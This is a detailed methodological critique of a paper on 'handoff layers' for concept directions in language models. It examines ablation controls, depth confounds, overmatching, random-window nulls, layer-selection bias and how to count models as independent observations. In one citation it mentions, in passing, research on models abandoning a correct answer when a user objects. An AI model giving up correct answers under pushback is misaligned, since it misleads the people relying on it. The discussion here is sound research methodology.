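The first version of the paper reported a difference between two kinds of attention. In multi-head attention, each head computes its own keys and values, which determine what it takes from earlier tokens, while in grouped-query attention several heads share them. Henry's blog post about the first version, *Enter The Concept Allocation Zone (CAZ)*, put the handoff layer's success rate at 78.3% for multi-head models and 47.1% for grouped-query models. The handoff layer won for most concepts in 11 of 13 multi-head models and 2 of 7 grouped-query models (p = 0.022).

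Henry withdraws this claim in the second version. With more models, the counts are 13 of 17 and 6 of 9, and the p-value is 0.462. Adding models accounts for only part of the change, because three of the original models also switched sides when he measured them again. Pythia-160M's win rate fell from 59% to 29% with the same number of contrastive pairs, and he can't reconstruct why. Win rates for individual models are too imprecise to support fine distinctions between types of model.

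### Reading at the peak or at the handoff layer

Henry also compared the two layers without ablation, in 102 cells from six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. He built probes from up to 200 contrastive pairs by two methods, difference of means and delta-PCA, and measured their AUROC on held-out pairs. Delta-PCA takes the main axis of the differences within pairs, which is usually close to the difference-of-means direction but can follow other variation between the pairs instead.

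| Probe | Difference in AUROC between the layers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | −0.0055 | −0.0165 to +0.0005 |
| Delta-PCA | −0.0000 | −0.0027 to +0.0023 |

Both intervals include zero, so neither layer has an established advantage. The ablation test favoured the handoff layers for most concepts in five of the six models, so the lack of a clear advantage for those layers here is unlikely to be due to an unfavourable choice of models.

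Henry doesn't state which layer's score he subtracted from the other, so the minus signs don't show which layer did better. His other results don't settle it, because they don't appear to cover the same data as the table. On average, difference of means beat delta-PCA by 0.0071 at the handoff layer and by 0.0045 at the peak. If these averages covered the same data, the two differences in the table would be 0.0071 − 0.0045 = 0.0026 apart, but they are 0.0055 apart, whichever way he subtracted.

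A similar discrepancy appears when he divides the comparisons between the two methods into three groups, according to how closely their directions agree. The gaps he gives for those groups average 0.028, several times larger than either 0.0071 or 0.0045. The averages may cover different numbers of training pairs, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. It would be unwise to rely on the third decimal place of any of these results.

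The difference between layers is small in any case. With 50 held-out texts in each class, the probe ranks 2,500 pairs of texts, and an AUROC difference of 0.0055 corresponds to about 14 of them. The choice of probe mattered more in a related test on the same models and concepts. Henry fitted difference-of-means and logistic-regression probes at the same layer, and their mean AUROCs were 0.965 and 0.998, a gap six times as large as the one between layers.

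That test also left little room for improvement. The difference-of-means probe already had an AUROC of at least 0.99 in 54 of the 102 cells, so even a perfect layer could have added no more than 0.01 there. The average could hide a real benefit in the 22 cells where the AUROC was below 0.95. Henry rebuilt the probes with as few as 10 pairs to make the test harder, but he reports how this affected the gap between the methods, not the gap between the layers.

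The reading result is therefore weak evidence that the layers are equally good. It suggests that, for fairly easy concepts with plenty of contrastive pairs, moving from the peak to the handoff layer gains little for someone who only wants to detect the concept. It doesn't contradict the ablation result, because retained percentages in that test were mostly far from zero, which left plenty of room for one layer to beat the other.

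### Settling or depth?

Henry's original explanation for the ablation result was that the direction has settled by the handoff layer. Removing a direction at the peak might do little if the model soon represents the concept along a different one. But the handoff layer is at least as deep as the peak in every segment, and a later ablation leaves fewer layers in which the model can restore the separation. Both explanations predict that ablation will usually have a larger effect at the handoff layer than at the peak.

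There is some sign that the handoff layer's advantage over the peak layer is greater where the direction turns more. In eight models, the handoff layer did not beat the peak layer for a majority of concepts, and in five of those (Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B and three Qwen2.5 models) the direction turns less than average. But directions turn more in wider segments, where the handoff layer is usually further past the peak, so depth could produce the same pattern.

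The other three models don't fit the settling explanation. Directions turn most in the two small GPT-2 models, which also have the lowest win rates. Henry attributes the low rates to the problem with ablation in these models. Pythia-70M doesn't have that problem, and its directions also turn more than average, yet the handoff layers won for only 7 of 17 concepts. Henry had said that failure in a model with strong turning would count against his method, and he concedes that this result does. He also notes that the model has only six layers, which leaves little room for the peak and the handoff layer to differ.

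The reading comparison can't separate the explanations either, because it changes depth and the supposed settling together. A difference near zero could mean that neither matters for reading, that they cancel out, or that the probes were too accurate for either effect to show. Both tests lack a comparison layer about as deep as each handoff layer but chosen without regard to settling. When Henry added such layers to the ablation test, most of the advantage disappeared.

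## What happens when the comparison layer is matched for depth?

The handoff layer loses most of its apparent advantage. When Henry ablated an equal number of other layers at nearly the same depths, the handoff layers gave stronger suppression in only 263 of 493 cells (53.3%), which is close to chance. His first version of this control had suggested the opposite, but it compared several handoff layers with a single, much shallower layer. The corrected result is good evidence that the exact layer his rule selects isn't special. It is weaker evidence about settling, because the comparison layers are so close to the handoff layers that the concept's direction may be equally settled at both.

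### The control as an algorithm

In the first version of his paper, dated 25 May 2026, Henry describes these steps for each cell:

1. List every layer after the end of the segment, up to the model's last layer.
2. Remove the handoff layer from the list.
3. Choose the remaining layer whose relative depth is closest to the handoff layer's. If no layer remains, skip the cell.
4. Compute the difference-of-means direction at the chosen layer, using the same contrastive pairs as before.
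5. Ablate that direction at the chosen layer and measure the retained percentage at the model's last layer.
6. Compare it with the retained percentage after ablation at the handoff layers.

If the control retains 45% of the separation and the handoff layers retain 40%, the handoff layers have an advantage of 5 percentage points. A negative advantage means the control suppressed the concept more.

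Step 3 uses only depth to choose the control layer, so the choice doesn't depend on whether the direction has settled. The handoff layer is the first layer after its segment, so the closest remaining layer is always the next one.

If settling adds something beyond depth, the handoff layers should beat this control. In version 1 they did so in 329 of 374 cells (88.0%) from 29 models, with a mean advantage of 32.5 points. These figures leave out ten cells in which ablation at the handoff layers increased separation. Including them gives 86.5% and 30.6 points.

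Version 1 concluded that the control ruled out depth as the explanation. It also cited the random-direction control as partial evidence against depth, an argument that version 2 drops. Henry wrote in the blog post announcing version 1 that a handoff probe is more stable because it catches the representation "after the model has committed to a direction".

### Why the first design failed

The handoff side of the comparison ablated one layer per segment. The control ablated one layer in total, which Henry had matched to the shallowest handoff layer. On average, the handoff side had 2.57 ablation sites at a mean relative depth of 63.9%, with the deepest at 95.8%. The control layer was at 36.3%. So the two sides differed in the number of ablations and also in depth, which the control was supposed to hold constant.

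In Pythia-12B, for example, the shallowest handoff layer is at 41% of the model's depth on average and the deepest at 97%. Version 1 reported that the handoff layers did better in all 11 of the model's usable cells, by an average of 61.3 points. With the corrected control, they do better in 9 of 17, by an average of 1.2 points.

A hypothetical 32-layer model shows how a gap of this size can arise even if settling has no effect. Suppose its segments are layers 0 to 8, 9 to 19 and 20 to 31. The handoff layers are then 9, 20 and 31, with 31 used because the last segment has no layer after it. The first design matches only layer 9, so its control is layer 10. Suppose also that each ablation removes 60% of the separation present at that layer, and that each later layer restores 10% of what is still missing.

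The control ablation at layer 10 removes 60% of the separation. The 21 layers that follow shrink this loss to 60% × 0.9²¹, or about 6.6%. On the handoff side, the model recovers in the same way after the ablations at layers 9 and 20. But no recovery follows the ablation at layer 31, which cuts the separation from 78.8% to 31.5%.

| Sites ablated | Layers | Mean relative depth | Retained at the last layer |
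|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff layers | 9, 20, 31 | 62.5% | 31.5% |
| First control | 10 | 31.3% | 93.4% |
| Site-matched control | 10, 21, 30 | 63.5% | 36.6% |

The first control gives the handoff layers an advantage of 61.9 points, even though every direction in this model is equally good. A site-matched control, which pairs each handoff layer with one comparison layer, reduces the advantage to 5.1 points.

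Most of the 61.9 points come from depth. Ablating layer 31 alone would leave 40% of the separation, so the two extra sites account for fewer than 9 points. Extra sites also can't explain a large advantage in Pythia-6.9B or GPT-2 XL, where ablating all the sites never beat ablating the best one. They might explain one in Qwen2.5-7B. Henry reports no control with a single deep layer, so the gap can't be divided between depth and extra sites across all the models.

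Version 1 contained a clue that something was wrong. The handoff layers beat the peak layers by an average of 7.8 points but beat the control by 32.5. Although the two tests didn't cover exactly the same cells, this implies that a layer past the first peak did roughly 25 points worse than the peak layers, when a depth advantage predicts it would do better. The likely reason is that the peak comparison used one peak layer for each segment, so both sides of that comparison had the same number of sites.

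The first design also excluded almost all the cells in which a single control layer would have been fair. If a cell has only one segment, its only handoff layer is the model's last, so there is no later layer to use in step 3. This excluded 111 of the 113 single-segment cells. The other two, both from OPT-350M, were included only because of a defect in that model's stored data. The advantage in those two cells was 6.3 points, but Henry disregards this figure.

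The flaw appeared again when Henry repeated the first design for version 2. The handoff layers scored higher in 361 of 382 cells (94.5%), by an average of 41.9 points. He couldn't reproduce version 1's exact figures, but the advantage was again very large.

### The corrected control

Version 2 of the paper, dated 12 August 2026, reports the comparison that an interim revision had noted was missing. Each handoff layer now has its own control layer. The last handoff layer has no layer after it, so its control has to come from inside a segment. This rule also restores the skipped cells, so the test covers all 493. The handoff and control results come from the same run, whereas version 1 compared new control results with stored handoff results.

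The handoff layers win in 53.3% of cells, and in the typical model they win for 9 of 17 concepts. A Wilcoxon test on the models' win rates, like the one used for the peak comparison, gives p = 0.456. If each model counts once, a rough 95% interval for the average win rate is 41% to 65%. The data are therefore compatible with a modest advantage for either side.

The median of the 29 models' mean advantages, which a few extreme models can't distort, is +0.3 points. The overall mean is −5.7 points, which would favour the control, but it is negative only because of the two smaller GPT-2 models, where ablation at the handoff layers often increased separation. Their means are −145.0 and −73.1 points, and without them the overall mean is +1.9.

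GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL show the change most clearly. Their handoff layers beat the peak layers for all 17 concepts, but they beat the site-matched control for only 6 and 5 respectively. The layers next to them shared whatever gave them an advantage over the peak. Llama-3.1-8B's handoff layers, by contrast, won for all 17 concepts in both comparisons, although their average advantage over the control shrank from 59.7 points in version 1 to 11.4.

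### How the result varies between models

Adding up the results for individual models gives these totals by family:

| Models | Number of models | Handoff wins | Wins per model, out of 17 | Mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 3 | 48 of 51 | 15 to 17 | +11.7 |
| Pythia | 8 | 96 of 136 | 8 to 17 | +5.8 |
| OPT | 5 | 58 of 85 | 8 to 17 | +4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 5 | 41 of 85 | 5 to 12 | −0.5 |
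| GPT-2 Large and XL | 2 | 11 of 34 | 5 to 6 | −2.8 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 1 | 4 of 17 | 4 | −3.0 |
| Phi-2 | 1 | 2 of 17 | 2 | −4.0 |
| Gemma-2 | 2 | 1 of 34 | 0 to 1 | −18.9 |
| GPT-2 small and Medium | 2 | 2 of 34 | 1 | −109.1 |

Henry says that the pattern doesn't follow model family or size, because the three models with 17 wins belong to three different families and range from 125 million to 8 billion parameters. His claim about size is fair, but his claim about family seems too strong, because the results for most Llama, Pythia and OPT models favour the handoff layers and the results for most of the other models don't.

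This difference could mean that the exact layer matters in some families, even though the overall average doesn't show it. But nobody predicted which families those would be, and the table was sorted after the fact. Models in one family also share an architecture and much of their training, so they are closer to one observation than to several. Individual win rates can also shift on remeasurement, as Pythia-160M's did, and Henry has no estimate of the typical shift.

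Henry has already withdrawn one explanation of this kind. Under the first control, the handoff layers did worse on average than the comparison layers in only two models, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Version 1 attributed both exceptions to sliding-window attention, in which a token can draw only on a limited stretch of the text before it. But Mistral-7B-v0.3 doesn't use sliding-window attention. In version 2, Henry attributes the Gemma-2 result to too few contrastive pairs and leaves the Mistral result unexplained. With the corrected control, Mistral no longer stands out much, because several other models do about as badly.

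### Does a small advantage remain?

Whether any advantage remains depends on which models are included. Henry considers two lists of exclusions that he had drawn up for other reasons. One drops the two smaller GPT-2 models, because ablation behaves abnormally in them, and the two Gemma-2 models, because their directions are unreliable. The other, from his companion validation paper, keeps the GPT-2 models but leaves out Gemma-2, OPT-350M and Llama-3.1-8B.

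He also uses two test statistics. One asks whether the models' win rates tend to be above 50%, and the other whether their median advantages tend to be above zero. With four sets of models, this gives eight p-values:

| Models included | Handoff wins | Mean advantage | p for win rates | p for median advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 263 of 493 (53.3%) | −5.7 | 0.456 | 0.804 |
| 25, without Gemma-2 and the two smaller GPT-2 models | 260 of 425 (61.2%) | +3.6 | 0.037 | 0.104 |
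| 25, as in the companion paper | 237 of 425 (55.8%) | −5.6 | 0.242 | 0.563 |
| 23, after both sets of exclusions | 235 of 391 (60.1%) | +3.4 | 0.055 | 0.162 |

Only one of the eight p-values is below 0.05. Henry built the grid to see whether the remaining advantage was stable. He takes a single significant result as evidence that it isn't, so he doesn't claim that advantage.

That decision seems right, though counting one success in eight slightly understates the evidence. Two of the four rows include the smaller GPT-2 models, whose retained percentages are hard to interpret. In the other two rows, the p-values range from 0.037 to 0.162, and the results weakly suggest a small advantage of about 3.5 points.

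There are two reasons to discount even that. Henry excludes the smaller GPT-2 models because ablation at their handoff layers has the opposite of the intended effect, and the handoff layers lost the comparison in 32 of those 34 cells. Leaving out models because the treatment failed in them almost always makes the treatment look better. The remaining advantage also comes mostly from a few models. Pythia-1B, OPT-125M, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B supply about three quarters of the total across the 25 models, while the other 21 average 1.1 points.

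### Is the corrected comparison fair?

The problems in this part are arguments from the design of the test. Their effects haven't been measured.

The depths still don't match exactly. For each handoff layer before the last, the nearest later control is one layer deeper, which should slightly favour the control. For the last handoff layer, the control must be shallower, which should favour the handoff side. In the invented 32-layer model, this mismatch at the end was enough to produce the 5.1-point advantage, even though the directions were equally good. The real advantage in the most favourable row of the grid is 3.6 points, so it could be left over from the depth effect. The mismatch is worst in small models, because one layer is 17% of the depth of Pythia-70M but 2% of the depth of GPT-2 XL.

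The control directions also fit their layers better than the handoff directions do. Each control direction comes from the layer where Henry ablates it, so the ablation removes all of the distance between the class averages there. At handoff layers before the end of the model, the handoff direction comes from one layer earlier, so ablating it leaves much of that distance in place. This favours the control and could hide a real benefit of the handoff layers. Recomputing each handoff direction at the handoff layer would remove the problem.

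A third difference is that the handoff sites always include the model's last layer, where the rescaling Jiang describes may leave the direction slightly mismatched with the activations. A control one layer earlier would avoid the mismatch.

This might help explain the very large losses in the smaller GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 Medium, separation was 145 points higher after ablation at the handoff layers than after ablation at the control layers. If ablation didn't work in this model, it should have failed at the control layers too. The problem seems specific to the handoff layers, and the last layer is an obvious candidate.

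Henry also reports a stricter version of the control, limited to the 40 cells in which every control layer comes after the end of its segment. The handoff layers won in 16 of these (40.0%) and averaged 2.8 points below the control layers. In the other 453 cells, where at least one control layer came from inside a segment, the handoff layers won in 247 (54.5%) but averaged 6.0 points below the control layers.

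The strict version is a poor test. Seventeen of its 40 cells come from OPT-350M, whose stored data have 23 entries for 24 layers. The other 23 come from five other small models, and the handoff layers won in only 8 of those cells. It is also unclear how these 23 cells qualify, because the last segment always ends at the model's last layer, which should leave no later layer to serve as its control.

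More fundamentally, we can't tell whether the direction has settled at a control layer from whether that layer comes after its own segment, because the segments leave no gaps, as Henry explains in his framework paper. In the 32-layer example, layer 10 comes after the first segment but is inside the second.

### Matching too closely

The corrected control can fail to detect an effect of settling even if that effect is large. In the 32-layer example, layer 9 is both the first segment's handoff layer and the first layer of the second segment. Its control, layer 10, is the second layer of that segment. If the direction settles by layer 9 and then hardly changes for several layers, as version 1 proposed, it is just as settled at layer 10. Ablation should then work about equally well at both layers, even if settling is the whole reason they both beat the peak.

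Epidemiologists call this overmatching. A comparison group can be so similar to the treated group that it has received much of the treatment too. In the earlier example of a school with a new reading scheme, comparing ten-year-olds with other ten-year-olds controls for age. But if the comparison children sat in on the same lessons, equal reading scores wouldn't show whether the lessons worked.

One reply is that neighbouring layers aren't so alike. Within segments, the direction turns by an average of 0.295 per layer, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.7 between neighbours. If it turns that much between layers 9 and 10, layer 10 is a reasonable comparison layer where the direction is unsettled. But then the direction hasn't settled at layer 9 either, because it changes again at the next layer, so the original account fails regardless of the ablation results.

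The average turn between each handoff layer and its control would show which of these is closer to the truth. Henry has published the activations for all 29 models, so other researchers could calculate this average without running any models.

Henry's procedure can't locate the handoff layer very precisely. In a separate check on 134 cells from eight models, he chose the layer once from each half of the contrastive pairs, and the two halves gave the same layer in only 55.2% of cells. With a different sample of texts, the procedure might well have picked some of the control layers as handoff layers.

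The control is therefore strong evidence against the claim that a segment's boundary is an unusually good place to ablate. If the boundary mattered much, moving one layer away from it should usually have made suppression worse, but in most models it made little difference. Henry accepts this, withdraws version 1's claim, and says the simplest reading of the advantage over the peak is that it is largely a depth effect. He also gives up the fallback position that the handoff layer is a good place to read a concept but not a special place to intervene, because he had used the same suppression scores for both claims.

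The experiments don't establish that depth explains the results, though it is a reasonable first guess because it accounts for both without further assumptions. The peak and handoff layers differ in depth and perhaps also in how settled the direction is, while the handoff and control layers hardly differ in depth and may hardly differ in settling. Neither comparison changes one factor while holding the other fixed. Version 2's conclusion that the data support probing after the direction has settled, rather than while it is still turning, is therefore too strong. Probing after settling may be better, but the results would be the same if deeper layers were simply better to probe.

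Separating the effect of settling from the effect of depth would require comparing layers at similar depths where the direction turns at clearly different rates. One way would be to look at all the layers within three of a handoff layer and compare the one where the direction turns least with the one where it turns most. The slower-turning layer should be the deeper one in half of the cells and the shallower one in the other half, so that depth cancels out. If ablation at the slower-turning layers still suppressed the concept more, settling would have an effect independent of depth.

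## Which other controls and statistical checks are needed?

The most useful missing control would compare concepts whose directions have settled with concepts whose directions haven't, at the same layer. This would hold depth exactly constant while settling varies, whereas the site-matched control holds depth only approximately constant. Henry has also compared the handoff layers with layers drawn at random from the whole model, but that test doesn't control for depth. For any control, researchers should choose the layer using different texts from those used to score it, and treat models rather than concepts as the independent observations. They also need a confidence interval before they can treat a non-significant difference as evidence of no effect.

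### Random layers from anywhere in the model

A useful rule for choosing layers should at least beat a random choice. Henry tested this in 13 models with what he calls a random-window null, where a window is a run of neighbouring layers as wide as the handoff ablation. For each cell, he drew 30 or 50 windows at random, computed the concept's direction in each, ablated it there, and compared the resulting reduction in separation with the reduction from ablating at the handoff layer.

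The handoff layer did better in 169 of 221 cells (76.5%), and the median ratio between the two reductions was 1.68. It did better for only 6 of 17 concepts in each of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and the smallest GPT-2. The GPT-2 result is uninformative because ablation at its handoff layers often increases separation. The Qwen results are evidence against the rule, especially as Qwen2.5-1.5B's handoff layers had narrowly outperformed its peak layers.

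Each cell also has a p-value, the share of random windows that reduced separation at least as much as the handoff ablation did. This p-value was below 0.05 in 18.6% of cells, compared with about 5% expected by chance, but most individual cells are inconclusive.

The 18.6% is probably slightly too high. Henry gives the smallest possible p-value with 30 windows as 1/31, which implies the usual correction, (k + 1) / (B + 1). Here B is the number of windows and k is the number that match or beat the handoff layer. But the median p-values he reports for individual models, such as 0.067 and 0.633, are 2/30 and 19/30, so he seems to have used k / B. If one window in 30 matches or beats the handoff layer, the p-value is 0.033 without the correction and 0.065 with it.

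Results from small models can hardly reach significance. In Pythia-70M, the handoff layer won for all 17 concepts, but no p-value was below 0.05. A six-layer model has at most six different windows, so 50 draws repeat the same few. If the handoff layer is one of those windows, about one draw in six will tie with it, and the p-value can't fall far below 0.17.

The larger problem is that the highest-scoring segments tend to lie deeper than random windows. A window drawn uniformly at random from the whole model lies halfway through on average, while the handoff layer of a concept's highest-scoring segment lies at 78% of the depth on average, with a median of 94%. In the invented 32-layer model from earlier, every ablation removes 60% of the separation and each later layer restores 10% of what is missing. An ablation at layer 29 therefore reduces separation at the last layer by 48.6%, while an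 ablation at a random layer reduces it by 18.1% on average. Only 3 of the 32 layers (29, 30 and 31) give a reduction of at least 48.6%, so the p-value is about 0.09. A rule that just picks deep layers would therefore beat the average window in every cell without reaching significance in any of them.

Henry's results show how much this matters. In the same 13 models, the handoff layers beat the site-matched control in only 105 of 221 cells (47.5%). In Phi-2, they beat random windows for 16 concepts but the site-matched control for only 2. The tests may also differ in other ways, because Henry doesn't make clear whether the random-window test ablates one handoff site or all of a concept's handoff sites. If it ablates all of them, it repeats the mismatch that spoiled his first depth-matched control.

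Researchers could control for depth in a random-window test by drawing windows only from a narrow band around the handoff layer. Or they could keep the windows from all depths, plot the reduction in separation against depth, and check whether the reduction at the handoff layer lies above the curve.

### Random heads from the same layer

Studies of attention heads offer a precedent for matching on depth. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and the heads researchers select often cluster at particular depths.

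*Thought Anchors* (2025) studies "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few sentences of a model's written reasoning and are more common in late layers. To test whether these heads matter for solving mathematics problems, the paper ablated them and, as a control, separately ablated an equal number of other heads in each of the same layers.

Ablating 512 of the model's 1,920 heads lowered accuracy from 64% to 28% when they were receiver heads and to 37% when they were control heads (p = 0.02). The drop with control heads was about three quarters as large, so without that comparison a reader might have attributed the whole drop to the receiver heads.

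Matching within a layer stops working when too few alternatives remain. In some late layers, receiver heads were the majority, so the control had to reuse some of them. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) has a similar limit when ablating random heads at one chosen layer. If the layer has too few heads, the paper ablates all of them and takes the rest from other layers.

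*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) compared a layer-matched control with an ordinary random one. The test used the smallest GPT-2, which has 144 heads, and the task was to complete a repeated sequence of four words. Huang ranked the heads on half of the examples by how much ablating each one lowered the log-probability of the correct word. Huang then compared the top five with 1,000 random draws of five heads on the other half.

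| Heads | Average drop in log-probability per head |
|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 |
| Random heads from any layer | 0.029 |
| Random heads from the same layers as the selected ones | 0.051 |

Three of the selected heads were in the first layer, so each layer-matched draw took three different heads from the nine others there. Drawing the replacements separately could have picked the same head twice. The any-layer draws were less strict because they could include the selected heads. Without those heads, the any-layer average would be about 0.015.

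The choice of layers therefore accounts for roughly 0.036 of the drop, and the choice of heads within those layers for about 0.36. Huang had to run the control to learn that layer matching changed little here.

Huang also found an error that no matched control would fix. A common implementation of ablation zeroes part of the attention output after the model has mixed the heads together, so it doesn't remove any single head. The faulty and correct versions shared none of their top five heads.

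This kind of control doesn't transfer directly to concept probes, because a layer has many heads but only one difference-of-means direction for each concept. Random directions are the obvious substitute, but they were already known to barely reduce separation. For a meaningful comparison within a single layer, researchers can compare different concepts.

### Comparing concepts at one layer

The handoff layer's depth varies by concept. Henry used each concept's highest-scoring segment and found that the median handoff depth across 23 models was 61% for specificity, 75% for formality and 96% for threat severity. If handoff layers mark where directions settle, the directions for some of the 17 concepts should have settled by 85% depth and the rest should not have.

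Simply comparing the two groups at that layer would be unfair, because some concepts are easier to suppress than others at any depth. The solution is to ablate each concept at several layers of the same model and fit

reduction in separation = concept effect + layer effect + s × settled + error

The variable "settled" is 1 if the concept's direction has settled by that layer and 0 otherwise. The concept effects absorb how easy each concept is to suppress. The layer effects absorb any effect of depth that all concepts share, and they can rise, fall or do both across layers. The coefficient s is the additional effect of settling.

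This invented example gives the percentage reduction in separation for three concepts at three layers. Asterisks mark cells where the direction has settled.

| Concept | Layer 10 | Layer 16 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 48* | 61* |
| B | 20 | 32 | 51* |
| C | 24 | 36 | 49 |

Between layers 10 and 16, B and C each gain 12 points without settling, so the extra depth accounts for 12 points. A settles between those layers and gains 18, so settling accounts for the other 6. Between layers 16 and 22, A remains settled, C remains unsettled, and each gains 13 points. B settles and gains 19, which is again 6 more.

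Simpler comparisons are misleading. The settled cells average 53.3 and the others 31.8, but most of that 21.5-point gap is due to depth. Comparing only at layer 16 removes the effect of depth and leaves a 14-point gap between A and the average of the other two. That gap can't all be attributed to settling, because A was already 8 points ahead at layer 10, before any direction had settled.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

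- **Depth affects all concepts equally.** Without settling, a move to a later layer must add the same number of points for every concept. This fails if later layers restore a fixed share of what is missing, because concepts with larger reductions then gain more points. Taking the logarithm of the reduction would fix that case, but not in the smaller GPT-2 models, where many reductions are negative. Researchers can check the assumption on layers where no concept changes status, since the curves there should be parallel.
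- **Settling has its own measurement.** The handoff rule won't do, because it doesn't test whether the direction has stopped turning. A better measure is how far the direction turns between neighbouring layers, computed on different texts from those that score the ablation.
- **Nothing else changes when a direction settles.** If separation also rises at that point, s will include the effect of the rise.
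- **The benefit comes at once and then stays constant.** Suppose it grows for several layers. A's continued improvement between layers 16 and 22 would then look like an effect of depth, and the estimate for B would be too low.

The concepts also need to settle at sufficiently different depths. In Henry's data, 12 of the 17 concepts have a median handoff depth above 90%, so the estimate would depend heavily on the other five. Researchers should fit s separately in each model and test whether the estimates tend to be above zero.

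This design may need little new computation. Henry already ablated each concept at many depths in 13 models for his random-window test. If he kept the position and result of every window, they could fill most of the table for each model.

### Picking the best of many layers

Picking the layer with the highest score tends to overstate accuracy, even when all layers are equally good. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 0.80 at all 32 layers and the researcher tests each layer on 200 texts. The standard error of each estimate is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200), or about 0.028. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard errors above the mean, so the best layer will appear to have an accuracy of about 0.86, although its expected accuracy on new texts is still 0.80.

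In practice, the layers' errors aren't independent. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, and researchers usually test all layers on the same texts. A text that is hard at layer 15 is probably hard at layer 16 too. If every pair of layers has errors with correlation r, then

expected best score ≈ 0.80 + 2.07 × 0.028 × √(1 − r)

This gives 0.84 when r is 0.5 and 0.82 when r is 0.9. The bias also shrinks if a few layers are truly better than the rest, because the others are then unlikely to score highest.

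*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured the bias by probing twelve layers per model and comparing the best layer's accuracy with that of a layer chosen on other data. The average difference was between 0.001 and 0.019, depending on the task. An earlier version of the analysis probed every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more chances to score high by luck. Probing twelve layers in every model removed that advantage.

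*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) also found that the exact choice of layer made little difference. In each model, the top three candidate layers differed by less than 0.015 in partial correlation, the paper's measure. Even so, 9 of 12 models scored lower on a separate test split than on the data used to choose the layer. The average absolute difference across all 12 models was 4.3%.

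The bias can be much larger. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probes models of brain recordings rather than language, found that choosing the layer on test data raised the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the model's output only because of this bias. In one of them, choosing the layer on separate validation data turned an advantage of 0.006 into a deficit of 0.139.

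A researcher can avoid the bias by choosing the layer without looking at the test data. Bajwa and Poesio do this by cross-validating on the training set. They also keep both members of a contrastive pair in the same fold, because otherwise a probe could be tested on a near-copy of a text it was trained on.

When there are too few texts for a fixed test set, nested cross-validation uses them more fully. The researcher sets aside some texts for testing, runs cross-validation on the rest to choose a layer, and scores that layer on the texts set aside. The researcher then repeats this with different splits and averages the scores. The average estimates how well the rule for choosing a layer performs, rather than how good one particular layer is, so the method is well suited to comparing such rules.

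The chosen layer often changes from split to split. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used nested cross-validation with 50 splits of 444 programming tasks. The procedure chose layer 30 most often, but in only 16 splits, and it chose layer 29 in 13. Reporting only layer 30 would make the choice look more certain than it was.

Henry's split-half check on 134 cells from eight models also tested whether his handoff advantage came from choosing layers that scored well by chance. He chose the handoff layer on one half of the contrastive pairs, and computed, ablated and scored the directions on the other half. The handoff layers beat the peak in 112 cells, compared with 113 when he used the same half to choose and score the layer. So selection on noise doesn't explain the advantage over the peak.

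The two halves gave the same layer in only about half of the cells. Henry infers from this that finding the right region matters more than finding the exact layer, which fits the site-matched result. But the check can't distinguish settling from depth, because the handoff layer comes after the peak whichever half is used to select it. With the usual selection, the handoff layers won 84.3% of these cells, compared with 69.2% in his full data, so the eight models may be a favourable sample.

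A permutation test can account for the search for the best layer. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, searched up to 1,920 attention heads per model for ones that predict whether the model will abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They shuffled the labels 200 times, repeated the whole search each time, and recorded the best score. A head had to beat the 95th percentile of these best scores. The same method works for layers, but it only tests whether the best layer has a real signal and doesn't correct the inflated score reported for that layer.

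If researchers have no separate data for the choice, they can still report the best score as an upper limit. He and colleagues, for example, try many versions of a model's output weights and report the one that works best.

### What each control holds fixed

| Control | Holds fixed | Lets vary | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions at the handoff layer | Layer and number of sites | Whether the direction relates to the concept | Can't compare layers |
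| Neighbouring layers, one per site | Number of sites and, approximately, depth | Exact layer | Neighbours may be equally settled |
| Random windows from any depth | Concept and width of the ablation | Depth and exact layer | Handoff layers are usually deeper |
| Random heads from the same layers | Layer and number of heads | Which heads the researcher ablates | Has no direct equivalent for concept directions |
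| Two kinds of probe at one layer | Layer, concept and texts | How the researcher computes the direction | Can't compare layers |
| Several concepts and layers, with an effect for each | Average effects of concept and layer | Whether the direction has settled | Depth may affect some concepts more than others |
| Choosing the layer on one half of the texts | Selection rule and scoring texts | Which texts determine the layer | The rules still pick different depths |

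### Why 17 concepts are not 17 trials

A significance test that counts each of Henry's 493 cells as a separate trial would greatly overstate the evidence. Cells from the same model share its weights, number of layers and any quirks in how ablation affects it. In the site-matched comparison, the handoff layers won for all 17 concepts in three models and for at most one concept in each of four others. Such extreme results would almost never occur if the cells were independent and each had about an even chance of a win.

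A standard approximation shows how much information is lost. If N cells come in groups of m, and results within a group have correlation ρ, they are worth about as much as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cells. The spread of Henry's win rates implies a ρ of about 0.36, so his 493 cells are worth about 73 independent ones.

His Wilcoxon tests avoid this problem by using one win rate per model. The comparison with the peak layer gave a p-value of 0.00134. Treating the cells as independent would have given a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶, which supports the same conclusion but greatly overstates the certainty that 29 models can provide.

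The choice of unit matters more when the result is close to even. The following intervals for the site-matched control are rough calculations from Henry's results for each model:

| Unit | Number | Average handoff win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 493 | 53% | 49% to 58% |
| Model | 29 | 53% | 41% to 65% |
| Model family | 8 | 42% | 15% to 70% |

The average falls in the last row because Mistral, Phi and Gemma-2 each count as much as the eight Pythia models combined. Family may be too coarse a unit, since models in the same family can behave very differently. But there are only eight observations for judging whether the rule will work in a new family.

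Henry didn't run a model-level test for the random windows. A similar calculation from his figures gives an average win rate of 76%, with an interval of about 60% to 93%. Pooling all 221 cells would give an interval of 71% to 82%.

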